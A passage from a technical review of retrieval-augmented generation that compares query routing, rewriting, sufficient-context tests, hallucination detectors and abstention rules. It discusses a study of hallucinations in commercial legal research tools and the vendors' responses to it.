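| Always uses HippoRAG 2 | 55.4 |
| Lets the classifier choose | 55.1 |
| Lets the classifier choose, and rewrites uncertain questions | 56.3 |
| Lets a language model choose | 52.0 |

The classifier did nearly as well as always using the graph, while sending many questions to the cheaper search, including 59% of those from HotpotQA. It also did better than a language model that sorted questions into factual and reasoning questions, and it doesn't need an extra model call.

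The rewriting step applies only to questions that the classifier sends to the graph with low confidence. It breaks the question into links and leaves a placeholder for the unknown name. For a question about the original line of the railroad that William Howard worked for, it links Howard to an unnamed railroad and that railroad to its original line. HippoRAG 2 had answered "Maryland", but with the rewrite it correctly described a line running west from the port of Baltimore to Sandy Hook. Rewriting all the questions sent to the graph improved results only slightly more, which fits Kotte's warning against routine rewriting.

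A router's score can also hide a bad choice of methods. When Guo and colleagues combined the embedding search with GraphRAG instead, their full system scored 49.7, clearly better than GraphRAG alone (43.3). But the embedding search alone scored 51.3, so they would have done better not to use the graph at all.

Neither of these routers chooses between rewriting, correction and a summary tree. An operator who wants a router that does would have to build it and test it on real questions.

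### Matching methods to failures

The methods address different failures, so an average score can hide a large benefit for one kind of question. The table matches each of the five points where a single search can fail with the method designed to address it.

| What goes wrong | Method | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query is a poor search string | Query rewriting | A rewriter trained on the documents scored 62.2% on a securities exam, against 50.3% without rewriting | Routine rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9% on personal finance questions |
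| The collection lacks the answer | Corrective RAG's web search | It beat plain RAG on all four tests with both generators | Always adding a web search to trimming gained only 0.3 to 1.3 points on PopQA |
| The passages are irrelevant | Corrective RAG's trimming, or Self-RAG's relevance grade | Trimming alone gained 1.9 to 3.9 points on PopQA | A relevance filter gained about one point with Llama 3 8B |
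| The evidence is scattered | A summary tree, or repeated searching | A tree gained 0.5 to 4.4 points on long texts; Search-R1 more than tripled plain RAG's score on MuSiQue | RAPTOR didn't beat embedding search on multi-hop questions |
| The generator misuses good evidence | Self-RAG's support grade | Removing the grade hurt results on ASQA | The model can repeat its own misreading when it grades |

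The evidence is strongest for query rewriting when users and documents use different words, and fairly good for trimming. It is weaker for web search than for Corrective RAG as a whole, because PopQA's questions are about facts that Wikipedia often contains. Web search could help more when the collection is small, but it can't find a private document that isn't online, and the system should abstain in that case.

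When the evidence for an answer is scattered, repeated searching suits questions that require a chain of facts. A summary tree suits questions whose answers are spread across one long text, but even then the measured gains are small.

An operator can check a sample of wrong answers to find the most common failure. If the collection contains the answer but the search results don't, the operator can reword the query by hand and see whether the right passage appears. If it does, query rewriting is worth testing. If the results already contained the answer, better search is unlikely to help much.

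## Why do false statements remain when the right passage has been found?

A generator can have the right passage in its prompt and still write a false answer. In Ma and colleagues' query-rewriting tests, the exact-match score was only 58.4 even when the retrieved text contained the answer's words. But a text can contain those words without answering the question, so checking for them can't show whether an error came from a poor passage or from the generator misreading a good one.

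### Passages that almost answer the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues offer a better test. They call a context (all the retrieved text in the prompt) sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage saying Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in the text shows which one applies.

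The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a live system can apply it to new questions. For the same reason, a passage that clearly gives a wrong answer counts as sufficient.

The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand. Looking for the reference answer in the text, as a hit rate does, agreed with their labels 81% of the time, and 13% of the contexts that contained the answer were still insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels without seeing the reference answers. These are the results for five models from 2024 on the same examples:

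| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

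The first column comes closest to measuring misuse of good evidence. Some of those answers may be marked wrong only because the source disagrees with the reference. In others, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them.

With insufficient context, the five models answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time, but each abstained more often than it answered wrongly. On larger question sets, Joren and colleagues report that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions. Thakur and colleagues also found wide differences among newer models in their Minecraft tests.

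Abstentions also fell with retrieval, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. But these figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions for which 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient, so most of the drop could be appropriate.

Models also answered many questions correctly when the context was insufficient. GPT-4o did so for 59.5% of such questions on HotpotQA. Some answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model filled in a missing step from memory. One question was which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played on *Married… with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role has to come from the model's memory.

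### The study of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial RAG products for American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, both from Thomson Reuters. The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the results describe the products as they were then.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before testing, so they could not select questions because the tools failed on them. Eighty covered general legal research, including bar exam questions. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the responses and agreed with the first grade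 85% of the time.

A response counted as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, and the last column below leaves them out.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
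| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions, and their answers weren't significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for a mistake. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26% of its responses would have contained an error. Length may therefore explain roughly half of the difference in the share of responses with errors.

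Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination. A response can have more than one.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

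The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which parts the generator received, so these are informed judgements. They suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw. About a fifth of all Westlaw responses contained a hallucination that involved bad reasoning, often about documents that seemed relevant.

### How a relevant passage leads to a false answer

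The simplest failure is misreading the retrieved passage. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that made the game.

When retrieved passages conflict, the model has to decide which one to rely on. Lexis+ AI found a recent federal appeals court decision that settled a question about employees' medical leave. It also found older lower-court rulings that used a different standard, and concluded that the question was still open. The sources were all real, but the lower-court rulings had less authority. A similar problem can arise with two versions of a company policy if the passages don't include their dates.

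A model may also rely on its training data instead of the retrieved passage. For example, Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed that change, and one mentioned it in the title. The model's training data probably contained far more text about the old standard than the new one, but this example alone doesn't prove that the training data caused the error.

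Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by replacing a name in a passage with a false one and seeing which name the model repeats. When Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia from the wrong year, their model's accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that it usually followed the passages rather than its memory.

Mishra and colleagues describe the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models often ignore relevant text in the middle of a long input. If a system retrieves twenty passages about Harrow Street and the tenth gives the footbridge's opening date, the model may miss it and take a date from the first or last passage instead. Moving that passage to different positions in an otherwise unchanged prompt would test for this directly.

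Adding more text also brings diminishing returns. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context barely changed, perhaps partly because there was little more text to add for some of their question sets.

Finally, the model can add something that no passage contains. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court can't excuse a missed one. The rules have no such paragraph. The idea seems to have come from a 1996 court decision among the retrieved documents, and the model attributed it to the rules, a more authoritative source.

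### The vendors' replies and later evidence

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company objected, in a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into primary law and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. It later gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

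In June 2024, Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied on behalf of Thomson Reuters that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. He suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. In the internal tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, but the reply doesn't include the questions or the graded answers.

LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. It also narrowed its claim in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, writing that its promise was "not perfection", but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. A linked case can be real and still not support the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that a different judge had decided.

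The vendors' objection to the choice of questions is partly valid, because Magesh and colleagues made their questions difficult on purpose, and they don't present 33% as the rate for everyday use. But they set out to test the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and their results show that it had not. At least one lawyer had taken the marketing seriously. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), an attorney defended a faulty filing by quoting Lexis's assurance about its citations, and the court imposed a $3,500 fine.

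Both companies have since released newer products. Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* tested three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that all four scored higher than a group of lawyers and within four points of each other. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing. The overall score also combines accuracy with other qualities, so it isn't a hallucination rate and doesn't update the figures for Lexis or Westlaw.

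Court records show that newer tools still produce errors. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after the August 2025 release, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 such cases across all AI tools, more than half of which (1,264) date from 2026. These totals depend on how many people use AI and how often someone checks, so they don't show how often the tools make errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that the reported incidents have come largely from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms.

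### Checking each claim

Before showing an answer to the user, a system can split it into separate claims, compare each with the retrieved passages, and remove or mark those without support. For example, "The county paid for the footbridge, which opened in 1931" contains two claims. If the passages give the date but mention only a county loan, the system should keep the date and correct the claim about who paid.

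Many detectors of RAG hallucinations are trained or tested on *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 RAG responses in which people marked the hallucinated words. It covers question answering, summaries and text written from structured data. A small model fine-tuned on this collection detected hallucinations about as well as methods that prompted GPT-4. The responses came from six models, which *LUMINA* (2025) lists as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. A detector can therefore do well on RAGTruth and still miss the subtler errors of current models.

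A recent detector checks individual names, numbers and noun phrases instead of whole sentences. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first find the stretch of retrieved text that best matches each item. They score the match by shared words, similarity of meaning and agreement between numbers. The number score is

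$$\text{Con}(s,e)=\frac{|N(s)\cap N(e)|}{|N(s)\cup N(e)|}$$

N(s) is the set of numbers in the item, and N(e) is the set in the evidence. The method then makes small changes, such as removing the best piece of evidence or the punctuation, and checks whether the match still holds. A single model is trained on these scores to mark unsupported items.

Such scores can rate a false answer as highly as the correct one. Suppose the question is when the footbridge opened, and the evidence gives 1929 for the start of work and 1931 for the opening. The false answer "1929" and the correct answer "1931" each share one of the two numbers, so both score 1/2. Both dates also appear word for word in the evidence. Telling them apart depends on a separate check for contradictions and on what the final model has learned.

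With answers from Llama 2 13B, the detector reached an AUROC of 87.89%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector at this level might catch 80% of false answers while wrongly flagging 20% of sound ones. How useful that is depends on how common false answers are:

| False answers per 1,000 | False answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
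|---|---|---|---|
| 330 (Westlaw's rate in 2024) | 264 | 134 | 66% |
| 20 (GPT-5.4 with file search) | 16 | 196 | 8% |

As a RAG system improves, a larger share of the detector's warnings are false alarms. Removing every flagged answer from the better system would discard twelve sound answers for each false one. Showing users the warnings instead would preserve those answers, but users may learn to ignore them.

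Claim checking also removes true statements that the passages don't fully support, including many of the correct answers that models gave from insufficient context. It adds computation, and deleting claims can leave an answer abrupt or hard to follow. A language model used as the checker makes mistakes of its own. Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand partly because models couldn't reliably distinguish a court's decision from its other remarks.

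A claim that matches a false or outdated source will pass a check against that source. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the abandoned undue burden standard and cited a real case that no court had overturned. The answer matched the case but was wrong, because the case described the standard when it was still in force. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that legal checks should cover the date, the jurisdiction and the source's status as well as its wording.

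Filtering sources by status can also backfire. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as overruled. If so, the filter removed the citation that would have helped a lawyer find the mistake.

### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

A stricter system can decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient. The hand-labelled examples from Joren and colleagues show what this would cost if the system judged sufficiency perfectly:

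| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% → 54% | 66% → 85% | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 52% | 80% → 87% | 12 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% → 49% | 74% → 96% | 5 | 19 |

The rule works well for Gemini and Claude, but with GPT-4o it would remove more right answers than wrong ones. On MuSiQue, where 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, it would cut GPT-4o's overall accuracy from about 71% to 37%.

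Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with the model's own confidence. A simple formula estimates the probability that an answer is right:

$$p(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,s+c\,u)}}$$

Here, s is the model's confidence, and u is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Training sets a, b and c, and the system answers only when the result is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a = −3, b = 4, c = 1 and the threshold is 0.65. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.77 with sufficient context and 0.55 without it, so the system gives the answer only when the context is sufficient. At a confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.69 even with insufficient context, so the system would still answer.

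An operator can choose the threshold according to how harmful a mistake would be. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.75, as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, adding the sufficiency signal raised accuracy on those questions by more than five points compared with using confidence alone. Gemma 2 27B gained more than ten points on HotpotQA at the strictest settings but nothing on MuSiQue. It got only 18.4% of MuSiQue questions right, and training set the value of c to zero. Operators therefore need to retest a detector or abstention rule that works for one model and dataset before using it with another.

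Measuring confidence can take a lot of computation. For open models, the researchers generated 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For closed models, they used a less computationally demanding prompt that asked for the two most likely answers and their probabilities.

Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. Instead, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained without any "I don't know" answers never abstained. Fine-tuning on short answers apparently taught the model to always answer, and the 400 changed examples only partly offset this.

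### Answering only in quotations

The strictest countermeasure is to let the model select text but not write any. The model identifies the sentences that answer the question, and a program copies them from the document with a link to their source. Ordinary software can confirm that every word matches, so the system can't invent text such as a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules.

This loses much of what makes a generator useful. A system that only quotes can't explain a technical passage in plainer language, compare two documents or state a conclusion that no single sentence contains. If asked whether the footbridge was open by 1930, it could quote the sentence about 1931, but the reader would have to work out that the answer is no. For a multi-hop question, it could show the two relevant sentences but not explain how they connect. When no sentence answers the question directly, it has to abstain.

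Quotations can still mislead when they leave out their context. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, but the decision it cited had struck the law down. The description came from the decision's background section, and quoting that section word for word would have been just as misleading. A longer extract might have included the ruling, but the lawyer would then have had to read much more of the case.
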